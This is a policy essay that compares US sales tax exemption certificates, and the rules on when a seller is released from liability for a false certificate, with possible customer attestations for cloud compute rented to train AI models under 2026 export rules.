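# Sales tax exemption certificates as a model for customer attestation in cloud computing

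## Sales tax, rented computing power and the buyer's word

An exemption certificate is a form on which a buyer in the United States declares that a purchase is exempt from sales tax and gives the reason. The seller keeps the form and charges no tax. If the declaration later proves false, many states collect the tax from the buyer rather than the seller. Sellers accept these forms in a great deal of ordinary commerce, mostly without finding out whether the stated reason is true.

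Companies that rent out computing power have a similar problem. Governments have started to write rules that depend on who is renting large numbers of AI chips, and sometimes on what the renter does with them, but the company that owns the chips can't always tell. One possible response is an attestation, a formal statement by the customer about its identity or plans. The provider may rely on the statement, and there are legal consequences if it is false. Sales tax systems have used this kind of arrangement for decades, though nobody appears to have proposed the tax certificate as a template for rules on computing power.

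### A tax the seller collects for the state

Most US states tax retail sales, meaning sales to the person or business that will use the product. The seller adds a percentage of the price to the bill and passes that money on to the state. The Louisiana Department of Revenue's *I made a purchase of property for my own use*, a page of guidance for taxpayers, describes the vendor as the state's agent in collecting the tax. When a vendor fails to collect tax that was due, the department may seek it from either the vendor or the purchaser. So unless another rule applies, a seller who wrongly leaves the tax off a bill may have to pay it itself, long after the sale.

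Exemptions are about as old as the sales tax. The Sales Tax Institute's *Who Is Exempt, What Is Exempt* traces the oldest of them to *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the 1819 Supreme Court decision that barred states from taxing the federal government. State legislatures later exempted charities and religious organizations. New York's 1% sales tax of 1933 excluded food for human consumption. Most states also exempted raw materials, machinery and packaging for factories, because taxing every stage of production would tax the same product several times.

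State laws sort exemptions by the kind of fact they depend on. Rhode Island's statute, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, has three categories. A product-based exemption depends only on what the item is. Tennessee exempts textbooks, for example, according to the State of Tennessee's *Other Exemptions*, and a cashier can see whether an item is a textbook. An entity-based exemption depends on who is buying or selling. A Tennessee nonprofit pays no tax on folding chairs, but an ordinary customer buying the same chairs does.

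A use-based exemption depends on what the buyer will do with the product. In a state that exempts factory packaging, a food company pays no sales tax on plastic film it buys to wrap its products, but someone who buys the same film to move house must pay the tax. Resale works in much the same way. A shop owes no sales tax on a printer it buys to resell, but it does owe tax on one it buys for its back office.

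A cashier can't tell whether the sale of the chairs, the film or the printer is exempt by looking at the goods. Tennessee requires special certificates for most entity-based exemptions but not for most product-based ones, which fairly closely matches the distinction between what a cashier can't check by looking and what they can.

Tax disputes can arise even when the seller knows all the relevant facts. In a 2025 case that the Sales Tax Institute recounts, Kentucky's revenue department demanded nearly $59,000 from a Louisville food business over its salads, spreads and Italian ices. The department regarded them as taxable prepared food, and the company said they fell under an exemption for food manufacturing. The court sided with the company. A signed statement from a customer would not have settled the dispute, because it was about which category the food belonged in. Certificates help only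 where a fact is hidden from the seller.

### What happens when the certificate is false

Under the Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Rule 317.1*, the buyer gives its name, address, type of business, reason for exemption and an ID number on a standard certificate, and signs it if the form is on paper. The board oversees the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, a compact among states to make their sales tax rules more alike, and all 24 member states accept its common certificate. According to the board's *Exemptions*, the seller doesn't have to verify the buyer's ID number, except in Georgia.

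A seller who accepts a false exemption certificate normally doesn't owe the tax, though people often say otherwise. The North Dakota Legislature's *Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement*, which writes the compact into that state's law, requires each member state to relieve a seller that followed the procedure and to "hold the purchaser liable for the nonpayment of tax." The Iowa Legislature's *Administration of exemptions* has the same rule. A seller loses this protection if it commits fraud or encourages customers to make false claims.

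The misstatement probably comes from the default position that Louisiana describes. A seller with no certificate, or an incomplete one, may have to pay the tax, but a seller whose certificate is complete and untrue is much better protected.

If a seller doesn't collect sales tax on goods the buyer will use, the buyer owes use tax instead. According to the Washington Department of Revenue's *Use tax*, the seller collects sales tax and sends it to the state, while the buyer pays use tax directly to the state. The two taxes never apply to the same transaction. In the department's example, a construction company buys a printer and some nail guns from a seller who charged no tax. As the final consumer, the company must report the purchase and pay use tax at the state rate of 6.5% plus a local rate. If it avoided sales tax by misusing a reseller permit, Washington's version of a resale certificate,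 it also owes a 50% penalty, even if it didn't intend to defraud anyone.

The state can afford to release the seller because the law still gives it a claim on someone else. Otherwise, it would lose the revenue.

### What a cloud provider rents out

In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a cloud provider rents out processing, storage and networks. Customers remotely use machines in the provider's building and run their own software on them, unlike customers who buy access to a finished product such as a chatbot, where the seller has chosen the software.

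Cloud companies already act on customers' sales tax exemption certificates, though only a few percent of a bill is at stake. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges US sales tax on certain services and asks exempt customers for a signed, dated certificate with the same company name as the account. The exemption ends when the certificate expires, unless the customer sends a new one. The tax rate can also depend on who the customer is. According to the Sales Tax Institute, Maryland has taxed software as a service at 6% for individuals and 3% for businesses since July 2025.

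The customers who interest AI regulators are a much smaller group. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and a training run is the computation that finds good values for them. Chips pass data through the model, measure its errors, adjust the numbers slightly and repeat, often for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference, and it also takes a lot of chips if there are many users. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the most advanced training as work for data centers with tens of thousands of specialized chips in one place. It puts the cost of the workloads it covers at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Because the buildings and chips cost so much up front, developers often rent them.

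"Compute" is the usual shorthand for processing power, and people measure it in several units that are easy to confuse. Operations count the arithmetic in a job: every addition or multiplication is one. Chip-hours count the rental, one chip for one hour. Total processing performance, or TPP, is the unit in US export rules, and it rates what chips could do, whether or not anyone switches them on. For a single chip:

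TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers in those operations

A chip that can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The US export rule of November 2026 applies above a total of 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. It takes 750 of these chips to add up to that total. A customer that rents all 750 for 90 days uses 750 × 24 × 90 = 1,620,000 chip-hours. At full speed, the chips would perform about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Real training runs are much slower because chips spend time waiting and exchanging data. At 40% of full speed, for example, the total would be about 2.3 × 10²⁴.

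The provider knows the TPP when it signs the contract because it knows what hardware it is supplying. It can count chip-hours as they accumulate. It has to estimate the number of operations, which depends on how well the customer's software uses the chips. The provider can't tell from any such quantity who owns the customer, or whether the chips are training a language model or ranking products for an online shop.

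### Why governments want to know who is renting

Some of the interest in cloud providers' records comes from a need for general oversight. Governments that want to supervise advanced AI often have to rely on developers' own reports, and Heim and colleagues warned that these may not be reliable because developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. They argued that cloud providers' records would show officials where AI development is heading, link heavy usage to actual people and companies, and help investigators after an incident. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers.

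By 2026 the pressing reason was Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's most advanced chips. The United States restricts exports of these chips to Chinese companies, but export controls do not by themselves stop anyone from renting the chips in another country. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that renting them by the hour in Thailand or Malaysia was legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, had just begun to list the countries where Chinese firms were renting them.

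Three months later, the renters themselves expected the gap to close. In The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), three people familiar with the matter said Chinese firms were trying to reserve capacity abroad before Washington acted. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving some, and smaller AI labs were considering approaching suppliers in Southeast Asia.

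The new rule took effect a week after that report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the rule by citing what large amounts of compute make possible, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In outline, the rule requires a US license for advanced chips that will serve large amounts of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The license requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products or posts to show people online.

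### A fact the buyer knows and the seller doesn't

That rule's tests resemble those used for sales tax exemptions. Its limit to certain advanced chips works like a product-based test, and a data center knows which chips it owns. The headquarters test is entity-based. A provider can read the name on the account, but a customer with an address in Singapore may be owned, through another company, by a company in Beijing. The exception for recommender systems is use-based, so the provider is in roughly the same position as the cashier selling plastic film and has to rely on the buyer's word about how the purchase will be used.

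In both fields, the law depends on something the buyer knows and the seller does not, and someone has to be held responsible when the answer is wrong. Lawmakers can accept the buyer's statement and make the buyer liable if it is false. They can require the seller to check, and penalize the seller for missing what it should have found. Or they can have the state check and issue a number, permit or license for the seller to look at.

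Actual systems mix these approaches. Sales tax relies heavily on the buyer's word, but Georgia makes sellers verify ID numbers, and many states make a charity apply for its exemption with its charter and a letter from the federal tax agency. The November rule relies less on the buyer's word. Data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on indirect ownership, and the government then decides license applications case by case.

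Each of these choices has a drawback, which doesn't always fall on the party at fault. A seller that faces penalties for a wrong guess has good reason to charge tax to a charity whose paperwork looks odd, or to turn away a legitimate AI company with a complicated ownership structure. Checking by the state spares the seller that guess, but it requires staff and delays every honest applicant. If the law trusts the buyer, honest customers get through quickly, but the state risks losing tax on false claims that it never catches or catches too late to collect.

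That last risk matters more when an error is hard to correct afterward. If a buyer wrongly claims a sales tax exemption, the state can bill the buyer for the use tax owed, which is a known amount, plus a penalty. A training run that should not have happened has no obvious equivalent remedy, since the customer may already have the model by the time anyone finds out.

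## How a certificate releases the seller

In the states that have joined the Streamlined agreement, a seller's protection against a false exemption claim depends mainly on whether the certificate was complete and when the seller received it. These states seldom consider whether the seller believed the customer. Several other states protect only a seller that took the certificate in "good faith", meaning roughly that it had no reason to doubt the claim. A Mississippi store that relied on its customers' sales tax permits and asked nothing further ended up with a bill for $124,728.

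### What the seller has to collect

Section 317 of the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement sets out what a seller must do to be released, and Rule 317.1, in the Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Governing Board Rules* (2023), adds the details. The buyer fills in much of the standard certificate by choosing from the Board's lists. One has 20 types of business, such as mining, construction or "not a business", and the buyer picks one. The other has 13 reasons for exemption, such as resale, farming or being a charity, and the buyer picks one or more. A factory that buys a machine can choose manufacturing on both lists without explaining what the machine will make or attaching proof.

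The seller's job is to check that every field is filled in. Member states may gray out exemption reasons that their own law doesn't recognize, but they can't otherwise change the form or treat a certificate as invalid because it lacks information beyond the standard fields. Each state decides whether it requires an ID number, and it may require one from resellers but not from farmers. The seller has no duty to catch wrong numbers. According to an official interviewed in *Streamline Work Group Improves Exemption Certificate and Related Directions and Information* (2022), published by the sales tax software company TaxCloud, they are a common mistake on resale certificates.

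According to the rule, the lists exist to help states identify buyers whose eligibility they should verify. The seller collects and keeps the information, which an auditor may or may not review later.

The agreement lets a regular customer give the seller a "blanket" certificate, which covers later purchases of the same kind. As long as no more than 12 months pass between sales, the state can't ask the seller to renew it. A shop that orders stock from a wholesaler every autumn could therefore buy tax-free for a decade on a form it filled in once. The state may still require the shop to update its details or reapply.

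The certificate protects the seller only for what the buyer claimed. If a customer claims exemption for only some of the items on an invoice, but the seller can't track them separately and leaves the tax off all of them, the state may charge the seller the tax on the other items.

### Before and after the 90th day

A seller that obtains a complete certificate within 90 days of the sale doesn't owe the tax, and the agreement doesn't require it to show good faith. After 90 days, a seller can still be released, but the state may examine whether the seller should have believed the buyer.

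In the rule's examples, the state must accept a certificate that arrives 45 days after a sale. If a resale certificate arrives 100 days after the sale, the state must consider it but may apply the good-faith test. If the same buyer makes another purchase ten days after sending the late certificate, the test does not apply to that second sale because the seller already had the certificate.

A seller accepts a late certificate in "good faith" when the exemption claimed existed in the state's law on the day of the sale, could apply to the item, and is reasonable for the buyer's type of business. The seller needs some knowledge of the state's tax law to judge this, but does not have to visit the buyer or look into its affairs.

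A second deadline applies when the state asks a seller to support an exempt sale for which it has no complete certificate. The seller then has at least 120 days to get one from the buyer in good faith or to show by other evidence that no tax was due. It can still be held liable for the tax if an audit finds that it knew or had reason to know, when it received the information, that the information was materially false, or that it knowingly took part in evading the tax. The state has to prove what the seller knew or should have known.

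The agreement gives no reason for trusting a seller on day 89 and questioning it on day 91. A likely reason is that late certificates often exist only because an auditor has asked for them. The Missouri Department of Revenue's *Use of and Reliance on Exemption Certificates* summarizes a 1993 case in which a seller drew up the certificates itself, two years after the sales, and then got the buyers to sign them. Missouri's highest court found that the seller had not acted in good faith. A certificate like that is weak evidence of what the buyer told the seller at the time of the sale.

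*(Good) Faith No More* (Benton and Giovannini, 2012) gives three examples that show how much depends on the date. In one, a buyer claims an exemption for industrial machinery and buys golf clubs. In another, a convenience store that doesn't sell televisions buys one "for resale". In the third, an electronics store buys a video camera "for resale", and the seller knows that the store is upgrading its own security system.

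If all three buyers hand over complete certificates at the time of sale, section 317 releases all three sellers, unless the state can show fraud. If the certificates arrive on day 100, the one for the golf clubs fails because no machinery exemption could apply to them, and the one for the television very probably fails because the claim is unreasonable for that kind of shop. The camera certificate passes all three parts of the test, since electronics stores resell cameras. If it came only after the state requested it, an auditor could still argue that the seller had reason to know the claim was false, but would have to prove it.

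### What cancels the release

Besides fraud by the seller and soliciting false claims, section 317 has a third exception, which is narrower than summaries tend to suggest. It applies only when the buyer claims an entity-based exemption and receives the goods at a location the seller operates, and that location's state provides a certificate clearly indicating that the exemption isn't available there. A state can meet this last condition by graying out the exemption reason on the uniform form and posting the form on its website.

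New Jersey had done this by 2011 for tribal governments, charities, and religious and educational organizations, according to the New Jersey Division of Taxation's *Exemption Administration Related to Accepting Certificates* (2011). A New Jersey shop that accepted the uniform form from a church group buying chairs at the counter would therefore have had no protection. If the shop had delivered the same chairs to the church hall, the exception would not have applied, because the buyer would have received them away from the shop. The exception also doesn't cover use-based claims, so it doesn't apply to the seller of the golf clubs.

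Benton and Giovannini, writing for the law firm Alston & Bird, preferred the view that a seller doesn't commit fraud just by accepting a statement it can see is untrue. Fraud normally involves an intent to deceive, and a seller that has neither encouraged the false claim nor colluded with the buyer hasn't shown any. They also found it plausible that accepting the statement makes the seller a participant in the fraud, and they found very little authority from member states either way.

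The structure of section 317 gives their reading some support. Its drafters attached an explicit test of what the seller knew or had reason to know to certificates obtained after a state's request. They would have had little need for that test if mere knowledge already counted as fraud in every sale. New Jersey's history also supports the reading. From October 2005 to the end of 2007, the state used a standard it called "relaxed" good faith, which still withheld protection from a seller that knew a statement on the certificate was false. In January 2008, it dropped that condition at the point of purchase. Still, a seller that routinely accepts claims it knows to be absurd is taking a risk, since an auditor may see the pattern as evidence of intent.

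### A seller released from tax on its own services

The Washington Department of Revenue's *Det. No. 21-0048* (2023) shows how far the release goes. It concerns a dispute involving a company that rented audio equipment for concerts and festivals. Washington exempts certain objects, including sound systems, that artistic and cultural organizations acquire for presenting work to the public. Some of the company's customers rented only the equipment, while others also had one of its employees run it during the event.

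In 2017 the department began reviewing rentals from April to December 2013. It decided that a rental with an operator was a service, not an object, so the exemption couldn't apply. It also found that one customer, a registered nonprofit that had presented a certificate, didn't qualify for the exemption. The department billed the company for the uncollected tax.

The department's review division agreed that rentals with an operator were taxable, but it released the company from liability for every sale covered by a complete certificate. Washington's statute requires only that the seller obtain one within 90 days, and the division noted that this part of the law contains no good-faith requirement. It quoted an earlier decision that taxpayers have "no statutory duty to investigate the validity of the exemption being claimed." The published headnote describes the seller as accepting the certificate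 "in good faith", but headnotes are not part of the decision.

The division sent the case back so that staff could check which sales the certificates covered. It gave the company 120 days from the department's request to replace any certificates found to be incomplete.

Section 317 releases a seller on the basis of the certificate, regardless of who could have spotted the mistake. The usual defense of seller relief is that the buyer knows something the seller can't see, which fits the ineligible nonprofit well enough but not the operated rentals. Those rentals were taxable because the company's own employee was at the mixing desk. The company may well have misunderstood the law, but it knew the facts, and Section 317 still released it.

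### Where sellers still need good faith

The traditional rule still applies in states outside the agreement, such as California. Under the California Revenue and Taxation Code's *Section 6092* (2019), a resale certificate protects the seller only if the seller takes it in good faith from a person who is in the business of selling goods and holds a state seller's permit. Read literally, the section does not protect even an honest seller if the buyer turns out to have no permit. As of the 2019 edition of the code, the legislature had last amended the section in 1966.

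Under the Missouri Department of Revenue's definition, a seller acts in good faith if it is honest and knows of nothing that should have made it ask questions. A seller can fail that test without knowing the buyer's exemption claim is false, and it is then jointly liable with the buyer for the tax. If the seller acted in good faith and the certificate is wrong, only the buyer owes the tax. An unsigned certificate does not protect the seller.

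Missouri's Administrative Hearing Commission, a state tribunal, was less strict about paperwork in a 1997 case involving a supermarket. Missing certificates didn't defeat the exemption, because the staff personally knew that the buyers were purchasing for exempt purposes. Good faith depends on what the seller actually knew, so it can help a seller who was careless with paperwork as well as hurt one who was trusting.

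States have differed on what a seller must know or check for a certificate to release it. When Benton and Giovannini compared them in 2012, New York required only that the seller not already know the document was false. Texas used a "should have known" standard. Virginia did not expect sellers to police their customers, but did expect them to understand whether the goods fell within the wording of the certificate. South Carolina went further and required reasonable prudence in determining the facts behind a resale certificate.

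An example from Mississippi shows what the duty can cost a seller. Toolpushers Supply, a Wyoming company with a store in Laurel, Mississippi, sold pipe, valves and other supplies to the oil and gas industry. Mississippi has no standard resale certificate, so sellers keep copies of their customers' sales tax permits instead (Glickman 2023, *Mississippi Retailer Lacked Good Faith in Accepting its Customer's Sales Tax Exemption*). Toolpushers entered each permit into its sales system, which then charged that customer no tax on any purchase.

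Auditors reviewed Toolpushers' sales from April 2013 to June 2016 and found that some customers were oilfield service companies that used the supplies themselves. They billed Toolpushers $124,728, including interest and penalties. The company appealed and lost at every stage. In February 2024 the Supreme Court of Mississippi upheld the assessment in *Toolpushers Supply Co. v. Mississippi Department of Revenue*. State law defines a wholesale sale as one made in good faith to a retailer that regularly sells that kind of property, and it separately requires the retailer to hold a permit. The court reasoned that if the permit alone proved good faith, the good-faith requirement would have no effect.

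It isn't clear that any customer lied to Toolpushers. A permit establishes that a business may sell goods at retail, but it doesn't show what the business will do with a particular valve. The Court of Appeals gave the example of office furniture and cash registers, which a shop with a valid permit buys for its own use and must pay tax on. Toolpushers had treated the buyer's status as proof of how the buyer would use the goods. A signed certificate covering the specific purchase would at least have stated the intended use.

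Before the ruling, the National Law Review's *Equifax Rises from Its Grave* (2024) described the tax issue as how far a seller must audit its buyer's later use of the goods. The court did not really settle that question. Sellers in Mississippi know that a permit alone is not enough, but they have to guess how much more is required.

### Which states follow which rule in 2026

The Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Public Notice* (August 2026) lists 23 full member states and one associate member, Tennessee. California, Missouri and Mississippi are not among them. Missouri's present rule took effect in March 2024. The 90-day provision of section 317 was still in force in February 2026, when the board quoted it in a complaint about Georgia.

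Georgia is a full member but has not fully dropped the good-faith test. Benton and Giovannini believed in 2012 that the state's new law had removed the test for timely certificates. But the Georgia Department of Revenue's *Nontaxable Sales* still places the burden of proof on sellers unless they take a valid certificate in good faith. The Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Public Notice* (February 2026) found Georgia out of compliance on this and several unrelated points, and invited comments on possible sanctions.

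The board has limited means of persuading Georgia. Bloomberg Tax's *Georgia, Nebraska, Ohio Sanctioned by Sales Tax Uniformity Group* (2025) reported that it had already sanctioned the three states in May 2025. Nebraska then changed its law. But membership isn't legally binding and noncompliance carries no fines, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nebraska Falls Back in Compliance With Sales Tax Uniformity Pact* (2025), although the group can expel a state. A seller with customers in Georgia should follow Georgia's law, whatever the agreement requires of the state.

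### Who owes the $80,000

Suppose a company sells equipment for $1,000,000 in a state with an 8% sales tax. The buyer claims an exemption, so the seller doesn't collect the $80,000 tax. The table shows who owes it under section 317 and under a good-faith rule like Missouri's, excluding interest and penalties.

| The certificate | Under section 317 | Under a good-faith rule like Missouri's |
|---|---|---|
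| True and complete | Nobody | Nobody |
| False but complete, and on time | The buyer | The buyer alone if the seller had no reason to doubt it; otherwise both, jointly |
| Missing, and the sale was taxable | The state may bill the seller; the buyer owes use tax if nobody collected sales tax | The state may bill the seller |
| False, with the seller's encouragement | The seller loses its release; the buyer is liable too | Both, jointly |

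The two systems differ in the second row. Under section 317, the seller can have serious doubts and still owe nothing, but in Missouri the same doubts could cost it $80,000 if the buyer has gone out of business or can't pay.

A missing certificate doesn't make an exempt sale taxable. If the equipment was exempt, the seller in a Streamlined state has its 120 days to prove it, and if it does, nobody owes anything. If the buyer sends a false certificate during those 120 days, the result depends on the good-faith test. If the claim was plausible for that kind of business and the seller had no reason to know it was false, the buyer owes the $80,000 instead of the seller.

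In the last row, the seller loses its protection because of its own conduct. The buyer is still liable, even though the salesperson suggested the lie, because the purchase was never exempt.

### The case for letting the seller go

Whether a purchase is exempt often depends on something that happens after the sale. In one of Missouri's examples, a grocery store buys two dozen mops for resale and later takes six off the shelf to clean its own floors. The store owes tax on those six. The seller could not have learned this by asking on the day of the sale, since the store itself may not have known. As far as anyone could tell, the certificate was true when the store signed it.

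Even when the answer exists at the time of sale, finding it costs money, and it costs more for a company that ships to many states. In the TaxCloud interview, an official identified only as Christie went through the three parts of the good-faith test and argued that it was unreasonable to expect an out-of-state seller to apply them to every customer in every state where it delivers. Exemptions vary a great deal, and another official in the interview mentioned that Michigan has one for harvesters of aquatic vegetation.

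Sellers also want to know whether they are liable for the tax. Washington's auditors opened their review of the audio company more than three years after the last rental they reviewed. By then, a seller usually has no practical way to add tax to the bill. Under the 90-day rule, a seller can check on the day of the sale that the form is complete and know that, apart from the exceptions, it won't be liable.

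Christie pointed out that a buyer who gives one seller a bad certificate may be giving the same one to a dozen others, so it also makes more sense for the state to contact the buyer than to pursue each seller. Contacting the buyer also lets the state correct misunderstandings. Buyers often confuse the two kinds of exemption. For instance, some assume that being a farmer makes everything they buy exempt, when the law exempts only what they use for farming. A farmer who makes this mistake isn't trying to cheat anyone, so a seller trained to look for liars might not notice anything wrong.

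Benton and Giovannini pointed out that a state will find it much easier to show that a buyer didn't qualify for an exemption than to show that a seller meant to defraud it, because courts usually read exemptions narrowly. They therefore expected member states to audit buyers more often, and advised buyers to keep records as though every exempt purchase would be audited.

### The seller that never asks

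All of this depends on someone checking the buyer's claim. Under the old rule, sellers did some of the checking because their money was at stake. Benton and Giovannini acknowledged that section 317 removes this check and that states might worry more about abuse. New Jersey's tax division described the change as a shift of the burden from the seller to the state, and explained that the seller of a machine no longer had to consider whether the buyer could reasonably use it in production.

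A little arithmetic shows what the seller gives up when it stops asking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the claim on the $1,000,000 sale is false. If the seller had to pay the tax on every false claim, its expected loss would be:

10% × $80,000 = $8,000

The seller would be willing to spend up to $8,000 on a check that could settle the matter. Under section 317 its expected loss is zero, so it has no financial reason to spend even $50. A good-faith rule falls in between, because the seller pays only if it missed something it should have noticed.

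Neither extreme matches what the check is worth to the state. Suppose that the state would eventually recover three-quarters of the tax on false claims by auditing buyers. The check then saves it only the remaining quarter:

10% × 25% × $80,000 = $2,000

Full liability would push the seller to spend up to four times as much as it should, while section 317 gives it no reason to make even a check worth many times its cost. On the same assumptions, the check is worth 20 cents for a $100 sale, which is too little for a cashier to investigate anything. Most exempt sales are much smaller than $1,000,000, which is probably why the rule works tolerably well even though it gives sellers no reason to check. The figures in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to find. When TaxCloud's interviewer asked whether dropping the good-faith requirement had caused the states problems, Christie replied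 that the difficulties could not be specifically identified.

The objection loses some of its force because questions help mainly when the seller has evidence to compare the answers with. If a clerk at Toolpushers had asked each customer what the valves were for, a customer intent on avoiding tax would have answered "resale", and the clerk would have had one more unverified statement. Toolpushers arguably did have such evidence, since a state review board found that the company's own documents showed that the buyers were plainly consumers of the products, not retailers.

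Both the Mississippi store and the Washington audio company had evidence within reach that the sales were taxable, but only the Mississippi store had to pay. Washington's result is easier to defend as a consequence of a simple rule than as protection for a seller who couldn't have known the truth. A test of what each seller could have noticed would bring back the long arguments about good faith that section 317 was meant to end.

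States have partly replaced the seller's questions with reports on buyers. Many sellers hand their tax work to certified service providers, and the Iowa Legislature gives these providers the same release it gives sellers. Rule 317.1 requires the providers to regularly send the states summary information on each buyer that claims an exemption, so that the states can look for suspicious patterns and choose whom to audit. A state that sees a buyer's claims across many sellers can notice patterns that no single seller could. But this duty applies only to certified providers and to sellers that use certified software, and the information helps only if someone at the revenue department follows it up.

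The arithmetic also depends on how much the state can recover afterward. If it could recover nothing from buyers, the check on the $1,000,000 sale would be worth the full $8,000, and releasing the seller would look much less attractive. Rented computing power may be closer to that situation, because a training run is hard to undo. A cloud provider also resembles the audio company more than the seller of mops, because it keeps running its own equipment while the customer uses it. It therefore has more chances to notice a problem, but a rule copied directly from section 317 would give it no reason to look for one.

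## When lying pays the buyer

Once the law has released the seller, the buyer's honesty depends largely on what a lie would save and what it might cost. A buyer that falsely claims an exemption saves the tax for certain. If the state finds out, the buyer owes the tax after all, plus a penalty. Let T be the tax, p the chance that the state finds out, and θ (theta) the penalty as a multiple of the tax. On average, the lie is worth:

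T − p(1 + θ)T = T(1 − p(1 + θ))

A risk-neutral buyer, one that cares only about this average, will lie unless p is higher than 1/(1 + θ). This threshold does not depend on the size of the tax bill.

Washington's penalty for misusing a reseller permit is 50% of the tax, so θ is 0.5 and the state would have to catch two-thirds of the liars to remove the gain from lying. On the $1,000,000 equipment sale with 8% tax, a buyer that gets caught would owe $120,000 in tax and penalty. If the state catches one liar in 20, the lie costs $6,000 on average and saves $80,000. At that rate of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 19 times the tax to make lying unprofitable.

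No state audits close to two-thirds of its businesses in a year, but each audit covers several years of purchases, which raises the chance of catching a false claim. Suppose a state audits 5% of businesses each year, and each audit looks back four years and finds every false claim. A buyer then has about an 18.5% chance of being audited before a given false claim is too old for an audit to cover. To raise that chance to two-thirds, the state would have to audit about 24% of businesses every year.

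A penalty of 19 times the tax would also punish people who never meant to cheat. A farmer who misunderstood the farming exemption and underpaid by $800 would owe a penalty of $15,200. The Revised Code of Washington's *Purchaser liability* does excuse a buyer from tax, interest and penalties if it underpaid because it relied on wrong information from the revenue department about tax rates, boundaries or which products are taxable.

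### Records in someone else's hands

Most taxpayers apparently don't cheat whenever they can, even though this arithmetic implies that they should. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) cites a federal estimate of around 16% for overall US tax evasion. The estimate isn't specific to sales tax, but it is far lower than the formula predicts at ordinary audit rates.

Some people are honest, but the chance of detection also varies from one lie to another, and it is much higher when somebody else has already recorded the truth. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. Auditors thoroughly examined a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, randomly chosen filers in both groups received letters threatening an audit.

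According to Pomeranz's summary of the results, evasion was generally low except on the small fraction of income that no third party, such as an employer, had reported to the government. If people paid taxes only out of honesty, they should have declared both kinds of income about equally well. The comparison isn't perfect, since people who earn a lot of income that third parties don't report may differ from ordinary employees in other ways.

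Pomeranz's own experiments in Chile deal with that problem by comparing different sales by the same firm. Chile has a value-added tax (VAT) of 19%, which each firm pays on the difference between its sales and its input costs. A VAT with one rate and no exemptions has the same tax base as a retail sales tax, but the way it is collected leaves more evidence. A firm wants receipts from its suppliers so that it can deduct the cost, and its books therefore record the suppliers' sales. A household buying bread has no such reason to ask for a receipt.

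In the larger experiment, the Chilean tax authority sent letters to over 100,000 randomly selected firms, telling them that they were more likely to face an audit. VAT payments rose immediately and strongly, but the rise was much weaker on sales to other firms than on sales to consumers, even within the same firm. Pomeranz argues that firms were already cheating less on sales to other firms, where the customer's books could expose a lie, so they had less to correct. To separate the effect of the audit threat from that of receiving official mail, she compared the letter with two others, one appealing to taxpayers' morals and one unrelated to compliance.

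In the other experiment, Pomeranz took a group of firms suspected of evasion, and a random half of them received notice of a coming audit. The authority later managed to audit 1,527 firms and collected information on their trading partners. The warned firms' suppliers paid more VAT, but their customers did not. Suppliers had reason to worry because auditors would see their sales in the warned firms' books, while customers already had an incentive to report their purchases in full.

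Most Chilean firms at the time kept these records by hand, and the authority saw them only during an audit. The records still deterred evasion, but only when backed by the threat of an audit. Among the suspected firms, they had deterred little evasion until the notices went out. Official estimates of VAT evasion in Chile had ranged between 12% and 27% since 1990, so the tax lost a good deal of money despite this built-in evidence.

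### What a certificate adds to the buyer's risk

Exemption certificates create a similar paper trail. To protect itself, the seller collects a document with the buyer's name and claim on it. Releasing the seller from liability therefore helps enforcement, since the seller would have less reason to keep good records if those records couldn't protect it.

The trail is weaker than the one in Chile, though. In a VAT, the buyer gains by overstating the price and the seller gains by understating it, so each side's books check the other's. In an exempt sale, both sides are willing to leave off the tax. The certificate also contains only what the buyer chose to write. It proves that the buyer made the claim, but an auditor needs other evidence to show that the claim was false.

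An auditor can usually check a resale claim against the buyer's own sales. If a shop bought 40 printers tax-free, sold 37 and has none in stock, it has to explain what happened to the other three. A factory that claims to use plastic film for packaging has no later sales of film to show, so the auditor has to work out how much film its output should have needed.

Staff are another source of evidence. A review of tax research by VoxDev, an economics website, describes a 2016 finding by Kleven and co-authors that a firm finds it harder to sustain false records as more employees and business partners know about them. A false claim to have a packaging line would therefore be harder to keep up at a manufacturer with 500 workers than at a company with one director and no staff.

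A buyer that depends on its exemption also risks losing it, on top of paying the penalty. Suppose a shop owner uses the shop's resale certificate to buy a $100,000 kitchen for a private house, saving $8,000 in tax. With a 5% chance of detection and a 50% penalty, the lie loses money on average if getting caught would cost the shop more than $148,000 beyond the tax and penalty. If the shop buys $5,000,000 of stock a year, losing the registration that lets it buy tax-free would cost it that much in under five months.

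States can also prosecute deliberate fraud, and a shop owner may fear a criminal record more than a fine. Neither threat does much to deter a buyer that plans to make one large purchase and disappear.

### When back tax has no equivalent

In the tax formula, the buyer's gain equals the state's loss, so collecting the back tax cancels both, and the penalty is extra. The government can't undo a training run this way, because a customer that lied to get the computing power keeps the model and whatever its engineers learned from building it.

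Let V be the value of the finished run to the customer, after paying the rent and compared with the best thing it could have done legally. Let F be the penalty that the government can actually collect. Lying then pays unless:

p × F > V

Certain detection always deters a buyer from lying about sales tax, however small the penalty, because the buyer has to give back the whole gain. A compute customer who is certain to be caught could still profit from lying if the model is worth more than the penalty that can be collected.

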